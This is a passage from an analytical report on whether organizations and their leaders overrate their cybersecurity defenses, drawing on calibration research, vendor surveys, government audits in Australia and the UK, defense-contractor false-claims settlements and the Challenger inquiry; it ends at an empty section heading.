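### Finance chiefs' forecasts

Senior executives can be even more overprecise than students. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey surveyed American finance executives, mostly chief financial officers, every quarter from 2001 to 2011. They asked for a range that had an 80% chance of containing the stock market's return over the next year. The actual return fell within the range in only 36.3% of 13,346 forecasts.

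The number of forecasts makes this evidence look stronger than it is. Everyone who answered in the same quarter was forecasting the same one-year return, so the study has only 40 outcomes, and these overlap because the surveys were quarterly. A single crash could therefore make thousands of forecasts wrong. In the early 2008 survey, none of the 280 executives gave a range that included the 47% fall that followed.

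But the crash doesn't explain most of the result. Even in the calmest quarters, only 59% of returns fell within the ranges. The average range was 14.5 percentage points wide, while the middle 80% of actual returns covered 42.2 points. *The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) extended the survey and found that from late 2011 on, in years without a comparable crash, the ranges contained the return 24% of the time.

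Boutros and colleagues found that the executives' forecasts averaged about 5%, the same as the actual returns, so the executives weren't too optimistic. But they expected far too little variation. Similarly, a company could correctly estimate its average annual loss from attacks but dismiss the possibility of a year ten times worse.

Only 5% to 8% of those invited answered a typical survey, and predicting the stock market differs from judging one's own company. Ben-David and colleagues found, however, that executives whose market ranges were too narrow also gave narrow ranges for the returns on their own firms' projects. These executives' firms tended to invest and borrow more, although the study couldn't establish that overprecision was the cause.

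### Feedback and expertise

The finance chiefs could look up the actual market return every year, but it changed their forecasts very little. Boutros and colleagues found that executives whose range had missed the return widened their next one by about 2 percentage points, from an average width of 12.3. At that rate, it would take 14 misses to reach the 40.6 points that the market's history since 1950 implies. The adjustments shrank with each miss, and by the ninth the researchers could detect no widening. The executives who were worst calibrated at the start adjusted least, widening their ranges by 3.2% after a miss, compared with 23.7% for the best calibrated.

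Weather forecasters do much better. In one set of more than 16,800 rain forecasts that the US Weather Bureau collected in 1967 and 1968, the stated probabilities for the period just ahead differed from the actual frequency of rain by an average of only 3 percentage points. In 1951, by contrast, eight professionals in Salt Lake City gave probabilities of rain and snow that were too high across most of the scale. Allan Murphy, who studied weather forecasts, attributed the improvement partly to years of practice with probabilities. Forecasters learn within a day or so whether it rained and can make hundreds of forecasts a year.

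The psychologist James Shanteau compared professions whose experts were well calibrated with those whose experts were not. *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development* (Panko, 2003) summarizes the result as showing that experts tend to be well calibrated only if they get consistent and detailed feedback on their errors. Expert bridge players, who see the result of every hand and analyze it, are well calibrated. Blackjack dealers see just as many hands but have no reason to study them, and they are no better calibrated at blackjack than anyone else.

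Security staff get good feedback on some of their judgments and almost none on others. An analyst who investigates alerts quickly learns which ones were false alarms. But the owner of a system with a 5% chance of a breach each year should expect only one breach in 20 years, and may not notice it. The same person could therefore be well calibrated about false alarms but badly calibrated about intrusions.

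### Phishing, deepfakes and insecure code

Experience also has a limited effect on performance on some security tasks. In *The Effect of Security Education and Expertise on Security Assessments*, Allodi, Cremonini and colleagues (2018) asked 73 people to rate the severity of 30 software flaws in 90 minutes and compared their ratings with official ones. Participants with a background in security were more accurate than computer science students without one. But 19 professionals, with a median of six years in the field, had no clear advantage over 19 students specializing in security, so an organization can't infer good judgment from years of service. The experiment measured accuracy, not confidence, so it doesn't show whether the professionals overrated themselves.

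*MORPHEUS* (Desolda, Greco and colleagues, 2025) lists overconfidence among the factors that earlier reviews linked to falling for phishing, in which attackers send messages that trick people into revealing passwords or running harmful software. It also describes a review which found that people with advanced computer knowledge were more vulnerable to malicious software. This may be due to overconfidence, if these people overestimate their knowledge and take more risks, or they may encounter more threats. Researchers could separate the two explanations by sending everyone the same messages.

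Deciding whether a voice on the phone is real or cloned is like the task with the children's sketches. As fakes improve, people's accuracy should fall toward 50%, and the quiz experiments suggest that their confidence won't fall as far. Average confidence was at least 65% in all 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, including those where people did no better than chance. If the same held for cloned voices, employees whose accuracy had fallen to 50% would overestimate it by an average of 15 points or more.

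However, people taking a quiz know they should look for fakes, while employees get no such prompt on an ordinary working day. Fakes are also much rarer at work than in a typical experiment. If one call in 1,000 is fake, an employee who trusts every caller will be right 99.9% of the time. That employee could be 99.9% confident about each call, and so perfectly calibrated, without ever catching a fake. To learn whether its staff overrate their ability to spot fakes, a company therefore has to compare the share of fake calls they expect to catch with the share they actually catch.

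There is also some evidence that developers overrate the security of their code. Allodi and colleagues cite an experiment on encryption tools in which participants with security skills wrote safer code than the others, but not as safe as they thought. Ivory (2022), in *The Soft Skills of Software Learning Development*, describes a study in which researchers asked professional developers and computer science students how susceptible they and "the average developer" were to common security flaws. If most of them thought they were less susceptible than average, that would suggest overplacement. Researchers would also have to examine their code to show which of them were wrong.

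Panko made the same comparison between beliefs and results for spreadsheets. He asked 35 business students, each working alone, to build a two-year income forecast. Afterward, they estimated on average an 18% chance that they had made an error, but 86% of them had made one. They also thought that others working alone were more likely than themselves to have made errors. When Panko showed one class the results and asked who had been among the few to get the forecast right, well over half of those who had worked alone raised their hands.

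On a hard task, Panko's students both overestimated their own performance and ranked themselves too high, which Moore and Healy's students never did. The difference may be that Panko's students didn't notice their mistakes. Someone who can't answer a quiz question usually knows it, but a spreadsheet with a wrong formula still produces a plausible number. Flaws in insecure code are also hard to notice, because the code usually runs normally until someone attacks it.

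### The Dunning-Kruger effect

In 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning reported that the people who did worst on a test overestimated their performance the most, while the best performers tended to underestimate theirs. They argued that poor performers lack the skills they need to notice their mistakes. On this view, the organizations with the weakest defenses would also be the least able to recognize that their defenses are weak.

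Joachim Krueger and Ross Mueller, whose work Moore and Healy cite, objected that the pattern could arise without any such lack of insight. It requires only that most people think they are better than average and that everyone's self-ratings are only loosely related to their performance. If people place themselves at the 65th percentile on average, and each extra point of true percentile raises their self-rating by only 0.2 points, the bottom quarter, whose true average is 12.5, will rate themselves at 57.5 on average. The top quarter, whose true average is 87.5, will rate themselves at 72.5. The worst performers therefore overrate themselves by 45 points and the best underrate themselves by 15, even though the same rule determines everyone's self-rating.

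Luck on the test adds to the pattern, because some people end up in the bottom group after an unusually bad day. Researchers can remove this effect by using one test to sort people into groups and a second to measure how far they overrate themselves. Any remaining gap is real, but it doesn't show that poor performers have less insight than others. That would require evidence that their self-ratings follow their actual performance less closely than other people's do.

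A hospital with weak defenses that believes it is above average is in danger whichever explanation is right, but the explanation affects who needs help. If only the weakest organizations judge their own defenses poorly, regulators could concentrate on them. If all organizations do, even one with strong defenses can't rely on its own rating.

### Groups and institutions

Important judgments about an organization's security usually involve several people, and Panko's experiment suggests that this can help. He had 15 groups of three build the same spreadsheet as the students working alone, and 27% of the groups made an error, compared with 86% of the individuals. The group members probably corrected one another as they worked, because if three people had worked separately, all three spreadsheets would contain errors about 64% of the time (0.86³).

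The groups were better calibrated mainly because they performed better. They estimated a 13% chance that they had made an error, not much below the individuals' estimate of 18%. Four of the 15 groups made errors. Panko concluded that the groups were still overconfident, but the evidence for this is weak, because even if the true error rate were 13%, four or more of 15 groups would make errors about 12% of the time by chance. Similarly, a security committee's discussions may improve a company's defenses, but its members' agreement is not itself evidence that the defenses are good.

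Institutions also differ from groups of students in how they choose their members. Ben-David and colleagues cite a theory that overconfident managers who take large risks tend to either reach the top or lose their jobs, while more cautious managers end up in the middle. If the theory is right, the people who approve an organization's security ratings may be more overconfident than the staff who prepare them. The finance chiefs' narrow ranges are consistent with this, but the survey didn't compare the chiefs with their subordinates.

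A person's overconfidence on one task may be a poor guide to their overconfidence on another. Li (2024) compared people's performance at predicting baseball results, solving visual puzzles and guessing weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable across tasks. Overprecision may be more stable, depending on how researchers measure it. An executive who overrates her trivia knowledge could therefore judge her company's network defenses quite accurately, especially if she relies on test results instead of general impressions.

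Even people with sensible judgment may look badly calibrated when the events they are predicting are connected. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, showed that people who get no feedback on outcomes should expect to be well calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Breaches often aren't independent, because one flaw in shared software can expose many systems. Kadane and Lichtenstein still thought the laboratory findings of overconfidence were probably sound, but they were more doubtful that calibration experiments would much help people who estimate probabilities in practice.

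## Surveys that set leaders' confidence beside measured performance

Two companies that sell security exercises have surveyed security leaders about their defenses and compared the answers with results from simulated attacks. The surveys asked leaders about their own networks, which quiz experiments can't assess. Both companies report a wide gap between confidence and performance, but neither measured both in the same people.

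### Immersive's crisis drills

Immersive, a training company, commissioned a survey of 500 security professionals and leaders in the US and UK. *Cyber Workforce Benchmark Report* (Blythe and Cavalencia, 2025) reports that 94% believed their organization would be effective in a crisis. In Immersive's simulated ransomware attacks, the average decision accuracy was 22% and the average containment time was 29 hours.

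Immersive tested different people from those who had expressed confidence. It ran a crisis simulation with 187 professionals in 11 drills and a more technical exercise with 29 organizations. It is unclear which exercise produced the 22%. Blythe and Cavalencia attribute it to the crisis simulation in one place and the technical exercise in another, while Immersive's *The Confidence Illusion* (2025) attributes it to the technical exercise. Blythe and Cavalencia also describe the 29 hours both as the time to contain the attack and as the time to complete the exercise.

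The two percentages also measure different things, because 94% is a share of people and 22% is a share of decisions. A hospital's team might make many poor decisions during an attack and still restore its systems from backups within two days, in which case its security chief would have been right to expect an effective response. The comparison would be fairer if Immersive had asked the 500 respondents what share of decisions their teams would get right, or how many hours containment would take.

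A score of 22% is also hard to interpret without knowing what a competent team would score. Security Informed reports that experienced staff achieved about 80% accuracy in Immersive's exercises on familiar kinds of incident. Comparing the 94% with that figure instead would have made the gap look much smaller.

Immersive did measure confidence among people who took its exercises. Their confidence score averaged about 42.5% whether their answers were "OK", "good" or "great", so they couldn't tell their better answers from their worse ones. If the score is a percentage of certainty, they were much less sure of themselves than the survey suggests. Immersive also reports that participants were most confident in the areas where they did worst, which comes closer to showing overconfidence than the headline comparison does.

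The results provide little evidence about AI-enabled attacks. Immersive claims in its release that veterans lag behind on these, but the figure it cites is a 14% fall in senior staff's participation in AI exercises, which measures attendance rather than performance.

### SimSpace's lowest score

SimSpace sells simulated networks in which security teams practice against attacks. Its report *The State of Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) draws on a survey of 93 security, IT and risk leaders. Of these, 78% rated their confidence in their defenses at 4 or 5 out of 5 (77% elsewhere in the report). With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. Only 27% chose the top rating.

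SimSpace's *Nearly 80% of Security Leaders Report High Confidence in Their AI Defenses* (2026), a press release from May, compares that confidence with the company's own readiness score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of a simulated attack a team correctly detects, investigates and acts on. SimSpace announced that teams were scoring "as low as 30%", and later in the release it presented 30% as the leaders' actual performance. However, the scores came from SimSpace's customers, and the company didn't match them to the survey's respondents.

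The 30% is also close to the bottom of the range. SimSpace's fitted curve for the average score is

score = 0.476 + 0.143 × ln(number of exercises).

The curve gives 48% for a team's first exercise and about 71% for its fifth. Mature teams score from 60% to more than 80%. A first score may also be low because the team doesn't know the simulated network, which is less of a problem when it defends its own. Some of the later improvement may come from learning the exercise.

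TechIntelPro's *SimSpace Report Reveals 48% Gap in AI Cybersecurity Readiness* (2026) took the comparison furthest by subtracting the 30% score from the 78% of leaders who were confident. The result has no meaning. If every team in an industry scored 80%, the gap would be 20 points if all their leaders were confident and minus 30 if half were. Neither number would show whether any leader had misjudged a team.

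### Small organizations in Iceland

Cicenaitė, Welsh and Neukirchen (2026) avoided some of these problems in *Human Factors in Cybersecurity in Icelandic Small and Medium-sized Enterprises*. They work at the University of Iceland, had no product to sell, and asked the same organizations about both their protection and their incidents. They contacted 693 organizations and 130 responded, mostly small firms but also some public bodies and providers of critical infrastructure.

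About 71% of respondents felt protected against ransomware to some or a great extent, and about 70% felt protected against phishing and other scams. Yet 23% had experienced a security incident in the past year, 37% never audited their security, and 68% had offered no mandatory security training in that year. Cicenaitė and colleagues concluded that many respondents had a false sense of security.

The incidents don't establish that respondents were overconfident. About 30% of respondents did not feel protected against a given attack, so the 23% with an incident could all have come from that group. Or most of the victims may have felt safe. The researchers can find out by comparing each organization's answers about protection and incidents, and they plan to study how incidents relate to the other factors. They would also need to know how serious the incidents were, since an organization that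 caught an intruder within minutes might reasonably feel well protected.

The figures on safeguards are more informative, because the groups they describe must overlap. If 70% felt protected against scams and 68% offered no training, then at least 38% felt protected while offering no training. Many organizations therefore felt safe without a common safeguard, but they were not necessarily wrong. Cicenaitė and colleagues cite research in which simulated phishing campaigns, a popular form of training, often failed to change behavior for long. An organization that never audits its security has little evidence for its confidence, though its defenses may be good.

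Self-reported incidents would be an even weaker measure for AI-enabled attacks. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, polled 681 Europeans in February 2026, and 35% couldn't say whether an AI-powered attack had hit their organization in the past year (Compare the Cloud, *One in three European organisations cannot confirm whether AI-powered attackers have hit*, 2026).

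### Surveys that found doubt

Leaders are often less confident when surveys ask specifically about AI. For *AI in cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the consulting firm EY surveyed 500 senior security leaders at large US companies around the turn of the year. Of these, 46% (margin of error 4 points) were strongly confident that their organization could defend against a major AI-enabled breach. Among those already using AI in security, 85% thought their budgets were too small for AI-enabled threats.

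In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 46% of respondents agreed that they were not adequately prepared for AI-powered threats, though only 9% agreed strongly. The other 54% disagreed, so a slight majority felt prepared. The share who felt unprepared fell from 60% in 2024 to 45% in 2025 and then barely changed.

PwC's *2027 Global Digital Trust Insights* (2026), published in October, covers 3,934 business and technology leaders in 71 countries. Half of the security leaders among them named attacks on AI systems as one of their biggest gaps in preparedness. Markovic (2026) explains in *Botnets, adversarial attacks and data poisoning top leaders' AI threat list* that they were ranking their top five. Even a very well-defended company has five weakest points, so the ranking doesn't show how weak they are. Attackers also don't need to use AI to attack a company's AI system.

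*AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that 71% of organizations in ISACA's annual survey had run no exercises for AI-related incidents, 30% had not begun to plan a response, and only 3% had mature written procedures. Some of the 71% may have rehearsed ordinary phishing or data theft, which would partly prepare them for the AI-assisted versions. But few organizations can base their confidence about AI incidents on having practiced for one.

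The publishers of these surveys have as much to gain from reporting doubt as Immersive and SimSpace have from reporting overconfidence. Leaders who feel safe but might be wrong are potential customers for a test, and worried leaders are potential customers for Darktrace's AI defenses or EY's consultants. A commercial interest can influence which answers a company puts in the headline, though it doesn't make the answers false. For example, Darktrace could have announced from the same data that most organizations feel ready.

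### Where the line falls

Much of the disagreement comes from wording and from how publishers group the answers. Three more surveys show the range: Deloitte's *Future of Cyber Survey*, Sygnia's *73% of CISOs Unprepared for the Next Big Cyber Attack*, and ISACA's *AI-Driven Cyber Threats Are the Biggest Concern for Cybersecurity Professionals*, from late 2025.

| Survey | What counts as confident | Share | What the publisher sells |
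|---|---|---|---|
| Blythe and Cavalencia | Expects to be effective in a crisis | 94% | Training and drills |
| Deloitte | Somewhat or very confident in the security strategy | 85% | Consulting |
| SimSpace | 4 or 5 out of 5 for confidence in defenses | 78% | Simulated networks |
| Darktrace | Disagrees that it is not adequately prepared for AI-powered threats | 54% | AI defenses |
| EY | Strongly confident against a major AI-enabled breach | 46% | Consulting |
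| Sygnia | Fully ready to respond under pressure tomorrow | At most 27% | Incident response |
| ISACA | Very prepared for the risks of generative AI | 14% | Training and certification |

The lowest figures come from the strictest criteria. ISACA counted "somewhat prepared" among the 82% who fell short, whereas the insurer AXIS counted the same answer as prepared. The same group of respondents can also produce both high and low figures. In PwC's *2026 Global Digital Trust Insights*, the previous edition of its survey, between 43% and 55% of leaders considered their organization "very capable" of handling each of several weaknesses, but only 6% said so about all of them.

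### How confidence and doubt coexist

Wording isn't the whole explanation, because AXIS found both attitudes in the same people. About 94% of its American respondents and 76% of its British respondents felt prepared to contain a significant cyberattack, when its figures are weighted by the number of respondents in each role. For defending against AI-driven threats, the shares were 84.8% and 44.0%. At least 32% of the British respondents must therefore have felt prepared to contain a significant attack but not to defend against an AI-driven one. Part of the drop may come from the questions, since containing an attack is easier than preventing one.

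Leaders can also doubt their defenses and still think they are ahead of their competitors. AXIS asked respondents how well they would contain a major cyberattack compared with their industry peers, and 84% of the Americans and 64.8% of the British expected to be faster. If they were comparing themselves with one another, at least 34% of the Americans and 14.8% of the British were wrong. These answers are better evidence of overplacement than AXIS's figures on AI, which include the 65.9% for American chief executives. The printed AI question was about readiness for "risks related to your use of AI tools", such as employees leaking data through a chatbot, but AXIS presents the answers as beliefs about responding to AI-driven threats faster than peers.

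Answers also depend on the respondent's role. On that question about AI tools, chief executives in both countries were more confident than security chiefs. Similarly, in a survey by the SANS Institute, a security training company, 50% of leaders said their organization had a formal program for managing AI risk, compared with 36% of practitioners, according to Journal of Accountancy's *As AI use in cybersecurity rises, so do the risks* (2026). SANS surveyed only 57 leaders and didn't pair them with practitioners from the same organizations, so chance could explain much of that difference.

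In AXIS's survey, 81.9% of British security chiefs felt prepared to contain an attack, compared with 70.7% of British chief executives. This result doesn't support the idea that executives are overconfident and their technical staff know better. The security chiefs may know about strengths that the chief executives don't, or they may be rating their own work too generously.

Leaders who give themselves only an even chance against AI-enabled attackers may still be too optimistic. The hard-easy effect suggests that people's confidence falls too little as a task gets harder. The attackers have also changed since most of these surveys. EY and AXIS had finished theirs by January 2026, months before the release of the models that broke into Zero Energy.

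### What a survey can establish

A survey can show what leaders say about their defenses, how their answers change when researchers repeat a question, and whether those answers are consistent with one another. It can occasionally prove that some respondents are wrong or reveal confidence that lacks support. In Immersive's data, 90% of organizations believed that their departments coordinated well in a crisis, but only 41% included non-technical staff in simulations. If both figures describe the same organizations, at least 49% believed their departments coordinated well without having fully rehearsed it.

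To show that organizations overestimate their defenses, researchers need a prediction and a result from the same team on the same scale. SimSpace could collect both by asking each team to predict its score before its first exercise. If teams predicted 70% on average and scored 48%, they would have overestimated themselves by 22 points. If they predicted 40%, they would have underestimated themselves, though a headline writer could still contrast their low scores with someone else's confidence. SimSpace would also have to report the average for all teams, including those that did well, and the exercise would have to resemble the attacks the teams had in mind when they made their predictions.

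## Audits and inquiries that checked organizations' own ratings

Auditors can make the comparison that the surveys lacked by checking an agency's defenses against the same written standard the agency used to rate itself. The standards mostly cover ordinary protections such as software updates and backups. These protections matter for AI-enabled threats too, since the NCSC judged in November that good practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen. An audit can establish whether an organization has them, but testing how well they work requires a live break-in exercise.

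### Australian agencies and their auditor

Australia's federal agencies rate their own security every year under the Protective Security Policy Framework. Its cybersecurity rules draw on the Essential Eight, a list of measures from the country's cyber intelligence agency, the Australian Signals Directorate. The measures include updating software promptly, limiting administrator rights and requiring a second proof of identity at login. Until July 2022, only four of the eight were compulsory. An agency that had put all four in place and considered the others could rate itself "managing", the required level.

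The Australian National Audit Office checked three agencies that claimed to have fully implemented at least one of the four compulsory measures in 2018–19. Two were each wrong about one measure. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet had not fully restricted administrator rights, and the Attorney-General's Department, which ran the framework under which all the agencies rated themselves, had not fully updated its operating systems. The third agency, Australia's sovereign wealth fund, the Future Fund, was right about both measures it claimed.

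The auditors checked the following year's ratings at 18 of the largest departments and agencies. iTnews' *Fed govt cyber resilience unchanged since last year* reports that five had rated themselves as "managing" but only one had evidence to support the rating. The other four had either no evidence or insufficient evidence. Some of them may have had better defenses than they could prove, because an agency can update its software promptly but keep poor records.

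The auditors also found that some of the 13 agencies that gave themselves a lower rating had in fact met the requirements. The agencies said the discrepancies arose because they and the auditors had interpreted the scope and intent of the rules differently.

A year later, only two of 19 agencies rated themselves as "managing", and both had evidence to support that rating, according to iTnews' *Cyber basics still beyond fed gov as Essential Eight mandate looms*.

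| Year of ratings | Agencies claiming to meet the standard | Claims the auditors accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 3, for at least one compulsory measure | 1 |
| 2019–20 | 5 of 18, for the "managing" level | 1 |
| 2020–21 | 2 of 19, for the "managing" level | 2 |

The ratings seem to have become more accurate mainly because agencies claimed less. The share of agencies claiming the required level fell from 28% to 11%, while the number of claims with good evidence rose only from one to two. The gain in accuracy could also be luck. Agencies made seven claims over the last two years, and three had good evidence. If chance alone had decided which three, both of the second year's claims would have had good evidence one time in seven.

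The defenses themselves changed little. The Australian National Audit Office's *Interim Report on Key Financial Controls of Major Entities 2021–22* notes improvements in agencies' reported levels, but the auditors still found most agencies well below the requirement. Three agencies reported progress on several measures, and two reported lower ratings than the year before. A lower rating could mean that an agency's defenses had weakened or that it had judged them more strictly. Researchers would need to compare audited agencies with similar unaudited ones to learn whether auditing made agencies more careful.

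The totals don't suggest that agencies greatly overstated their compliance either. In 2018–19, 72% of agencies reported that they had not fully met the cybersecurity policy, so at most 28% claimed that they had. In its audits since 2014, the Australian National Audit Office had found 24% of agencies compliant with the four compulsory measures. The two figures cover different agencies and years, and individual errors can cancel out in the totals. Still, a government that believed every agency's report would have been roughly right about how many met the standard.

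### "Persistent optimism bias"

An Australian parliamentary committee, the Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit, drew a harsher conclusion. Its chair, Julian Hill, said that the Auditor-General had identified a "persistent optimism bias" in how agencies report. The *Chair's foreword* to the committee's report puts only "optimism bias" in quotation marks, which suggests that those two words came from the auditors and that the committee added "persistent".

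The Department of Home Affairs' *Executive Minute on Joint Committee of Public Accounts and Audit Report* quotes the committee's recommendation, which refers to "constant optimism biases which disguise the true situation". In iTnews' *Gov should seek 'external assurance' of cyber security maturity*, Hill says that agencies should not be able to disguise their vulnerabilities from the government. The audits can't show whether agencies believed their inflated ratings or knowingly disguised weaknesses, because the auditors compared ratings with records and not with what staff privately believed. The word "constant" also fits some years better than others, since both agencies that claimed the required level in 2020–21 could back it up.

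Officials have since begun using the term. The Department of Home Affairs, which now collects the self-ratings, is running a pilot to verify those from 2024–25. IDM's *Legacy IT Still Blocking Government Cyber Uplift* quotes the department's reason for the pilot, the "optimism bias commonly associated with self-assessment".

IDM also reports two figures for 2024–25, but the gap between them doesn't prove the bias, because both are self-ratings. Of 100 agencies, 79% rated themselves effective on technology, while 22% of government bodies reported having all eight measures at the required level. The 22% comes from the Australian Signals Directorate's *The Commonwealth Cyber Security Posture in 2025* (2026), whose survey includes 79 government companies and other bodies outside the 100. It also follows a much stricter rule, because one weak measure out of eight lowers a body's overall level.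 The Australian Signals Directorate itself warns readers to expect discrepancies between the two reports.

The survey also shows how a rating can fall without any defense getting weaker. The share of bodies at the required level was 25% in 2023, 15% in 2024 and 22% in 2025. During that period, the directorate raised the standard to keep up with attackers, for example by requiring login checks that resist phishing. The share that met the standard for login checks fell from 54% to 23% in a year. Many of the bodies that no longer met it presumably had the same protection as before.

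In 2026, the auditors reported on the Department of Parliamentary Services, which runs the Australian parliament's computer network. IDM's *Parliament House Falls Short on Essential Eight* reports that seven of the department's eight measures were below the required standard. The department had relied on substitute protections that didn't cover all its systems. It had little evidence for its earlier self-ratings, but had tested its protections before giving its latest one. Much as in the earlier audits, the ratings had become better supported while the defenses still fell short.

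### GovAssure in the United Kingdom

British departments also used to rate themselves in an annual "security health check" that nobody independently reviewed. From their answers, the Cabinet Office's Government Security Group estimated that 25% of government organizations met its minimum standards in 2022, according to the National Audit Office's *Government cyber resilience* (2025). In April 2023, the group introduced GovAssure, in which each department picks some of its critical systems and rates them against a framework from the National Cyber Security Centre, and an independent assessor reviews the rating and the evidence for it.

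When Bella Powell, the government's cyber director, gave the results at a Public Accounts Committee hearing in March 2025, she described resilience across government as "substantially lower than we had previously anticipated" (*Oral evidence*, 2025). That comparison alone is weak evidence of overrating. As Powell pointed out, the earlier standard was easier, so a department could have truthfully reported meeting it and then failed the new one.

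GovAssure also produced a much better comparison, between a department's rating and an assessor's rating of the same system against the same standard. The departments' ratings were again too high. The National Audit Office concluded that departments had "largely overestimated" their resilience, but it did not quantify the gap.

In this first year, departments rated 72 systems, and independent assessors reviewed 58 of them. The Public Accounts Committee's *Government cyber resilience* (2025) bases its findings on all 72, which were in 35 organizations, as Dunton (2025) reports in *Departments have underestimated threat posed by cyberattacks, MPs warn*. The National Audit Office bases its findings on the 58, the only systems that can show whether a department overrated itself.

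The Government Security Group required an outside review of every system that belonged to a lead department (one responsible for other public bodies) or supported critical national infrastructure. The 14 systems without a review therefore came from less central organizations. If those organizations also had weaker security, their ratings may have been less accurate than the ones assessors checked.

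Both Powell and the auditors noticed that the weakest organizations overrated themselves most. Kruger and Dunning found the same pattern in individuals. In both cases, the pattern could appear even if the weak and the strong were equally poor at judging themselves.

Vincent Devine, the government's chief security officer, told the committee that officials were "probably unrealistic in relying on self-assessment". He thought they had expected a gap between the departments' ratings and the assessors', but not such a large one. He attributed the slow response partly to the lack of serious incidents, in the UK or among its allies, that would have made the risk feel real. Devine said this was a personal view and probably the true answer, though not a good one.

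GovAssure may also have missed some of the government's weakest systems, because it excludes "legacy" technology that is too old for many of the standard protections. Departments had at least 228 legacy systems in March 2024, and the government rated 28% of them as having a high likelihood and impact of failure. That figure relies on the departments' own assessments. Joanna Davinson, then the government's interim chief digital officer, told the committee that about 15% of the organizations in a recent review couldn't say what legacy technology they had.

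An outside assessment can also go out of date. AISI found that Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, could take over a simulated network by itself, but that network was deliberately vulnerable. In April 2026, the government security official Michael Brunton-Spall told the National Resilience Committee that Mythos didn't seem to find new ways into well-secured networks (*Uncorrected oral evidence*, 2026). By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into the well-defended Zero Energy network.

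### American defense contractors

The US Department of Defense asks contractors that handle sensitive information to score themselves against 110 security requirements. A contractor starts with 110 points and subtracts one, three or five for each requirement it hasn't met, so the lowest possible score is −203.

In January 2021, MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor for the Army and the Air Force, reported a score of 104. In July 2022, an outside consultant told the company that its score was −142, which is 246 points lower on a 313-point scale. According to the Department of Justice, MORSECORP did not correct the reported score until June 2023, three months after the government subpoenaed it. In March 2025, the company agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations that it had made false claims for payment.

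The case may involve both error and overstatement. The company could have believed its score of 104 when it reported it, perhaps because staff counted protections they had planned but not finished. But in July 2022 an outsider gave it a much lower score, and the company left the old one in place for 11 months.

The Georgia Institute of Technology settled a similar case in 2025 for $875,000. The government alleged that it had reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide network that did not exist, rather than for the systems that held defense information. No court ruled on the allegation. Such mismatches can be innocent. In the Australian audits, most agencies had rated their computer systems as a whole, while the auditors concentrated on finance and personnel software.

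Neither settlement shows how often contractors overrate themselves, because prosecutors have no reason to pursue a contractor whose score is accurate or too low. The Pentagon began phasing in outside certification in November 2025. If it published contractors' own scores beside the certifiers' scores, the typical error could be measured.

### Warnings that become normal

Audits can reveal a gap but rarely explain how it arose. Investigators of major accidents often have better evidence about causes because they can question witnesses and read internal documents. Two well-known inquiries concern aircraft and spacecraft, but the people they describe, like security teams, had to judge protections that had not yet failed.

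The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds into its flight on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its booster rockets. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that managers had followed their own procedures, which over several years had led them to accept a growing danger, and that they had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

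Engineers had found hot-gas damage to O-rings after earlier flights. The design allowed for no such damage, so the first case was a clear warning. The engineers investigated, calculated that the seals could survive worse, and judged the risk acceptable. By the time later shuttles came back with similar damage, everyone expected it. When more serious damage appeared, the engineers did further analysis and widened their definition of what was acceptable. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

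The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, rejected the argument by some NASA staff that a seal burned a third of the way through still had a safety factor of three. The seals were not supposed to burn at all, he replied, so any burning showed that the engineers didn't fully understand the joint. He also found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100.

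NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions before *Challenger*'s last flight, but that record was weak evidence of whether the engineers or the managers had judged the risk correctly. Even if the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, NASA had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights without a loss. When the program ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. That rate was close to the engineers' estimate and more than a thousand times the managers' estimate.

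Security teams can slip into the same habit. The first time an administrator's account logs in from an unfamiliar country, an analyst may spend a day investigating. If the first 50 cases turn out to be traveling employees, the team will probably stop checking, which may be sensible, since analysts can't investigate everything. But it is dangerous to treat those 50 cases as evidence that the defense works, because none of them involved an attacker.

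Devine's explanation, like the managers' confidence, relies on a quiet period, which is weak evidence of safety. An organization may also have had incidents it didn't notice. In the year to mid-2025, the Australian Signals Directorate notified government bodies 223 times of possible malicious activity. It also found that only 35% of them reported to it at least half of the incidents they had seen, so it learns little about many of the failures that could correct the government's view of its defenses.

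An organization may keep the same rating of itself even after an audit. GovTech Review's *Some agencies unprepared for a significant cyber incident* reports that AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, agreed to the recommendations from an audit of how it handled cyber incidents but stood by its judgment that it could handle them. Its chief executive said the recommendations were partly about documenting what the agency already did. He may have been right, because auditors mark down undocumented work, but an agency can say the same about almost any audit.

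### Softened reports

On the evening before the *Challenger* launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA managers by phone not to launch below 53°F (12°C). The forecast was much colder. The NASA managers challenged the advice, and Thiokol's managers then conferred privately and withdrew it. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision to launch had not known about the engineers' objections.

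Vaughan doesn't attribute such gaps mainly to deliberate concealment. Managers at each level of a large organization give the next level a shorter summary, and doubts are easy to leave out. If each of four managers in a chain passes on 80% of the serious problems they hear about, only 41% reach the top (0.8⁴). A chief executive could then sincerely overrate a defense that the technical staff had judged correctly.

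The National Audit Office found that some British departments were reluctant to tell the rest of government about their cyber incidents. Cat Little, the head of the Cabinet Office, told the Public Accounts Committee that departments sometimes worried about their reputations, and that fear of being scolded by a parliamentary committee made officials reluctant to say that something was wrong. Public scrutiny can therefore correct one self-rating while making other officials less willing to report problems. Australia reduces this risk by publishing its survey results without naming agencies, which also avoids showing attackers which ones are weak. But anonymity makes it harder for the public to hold a weak agency to account.

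### Paperwork and conflicts of interest

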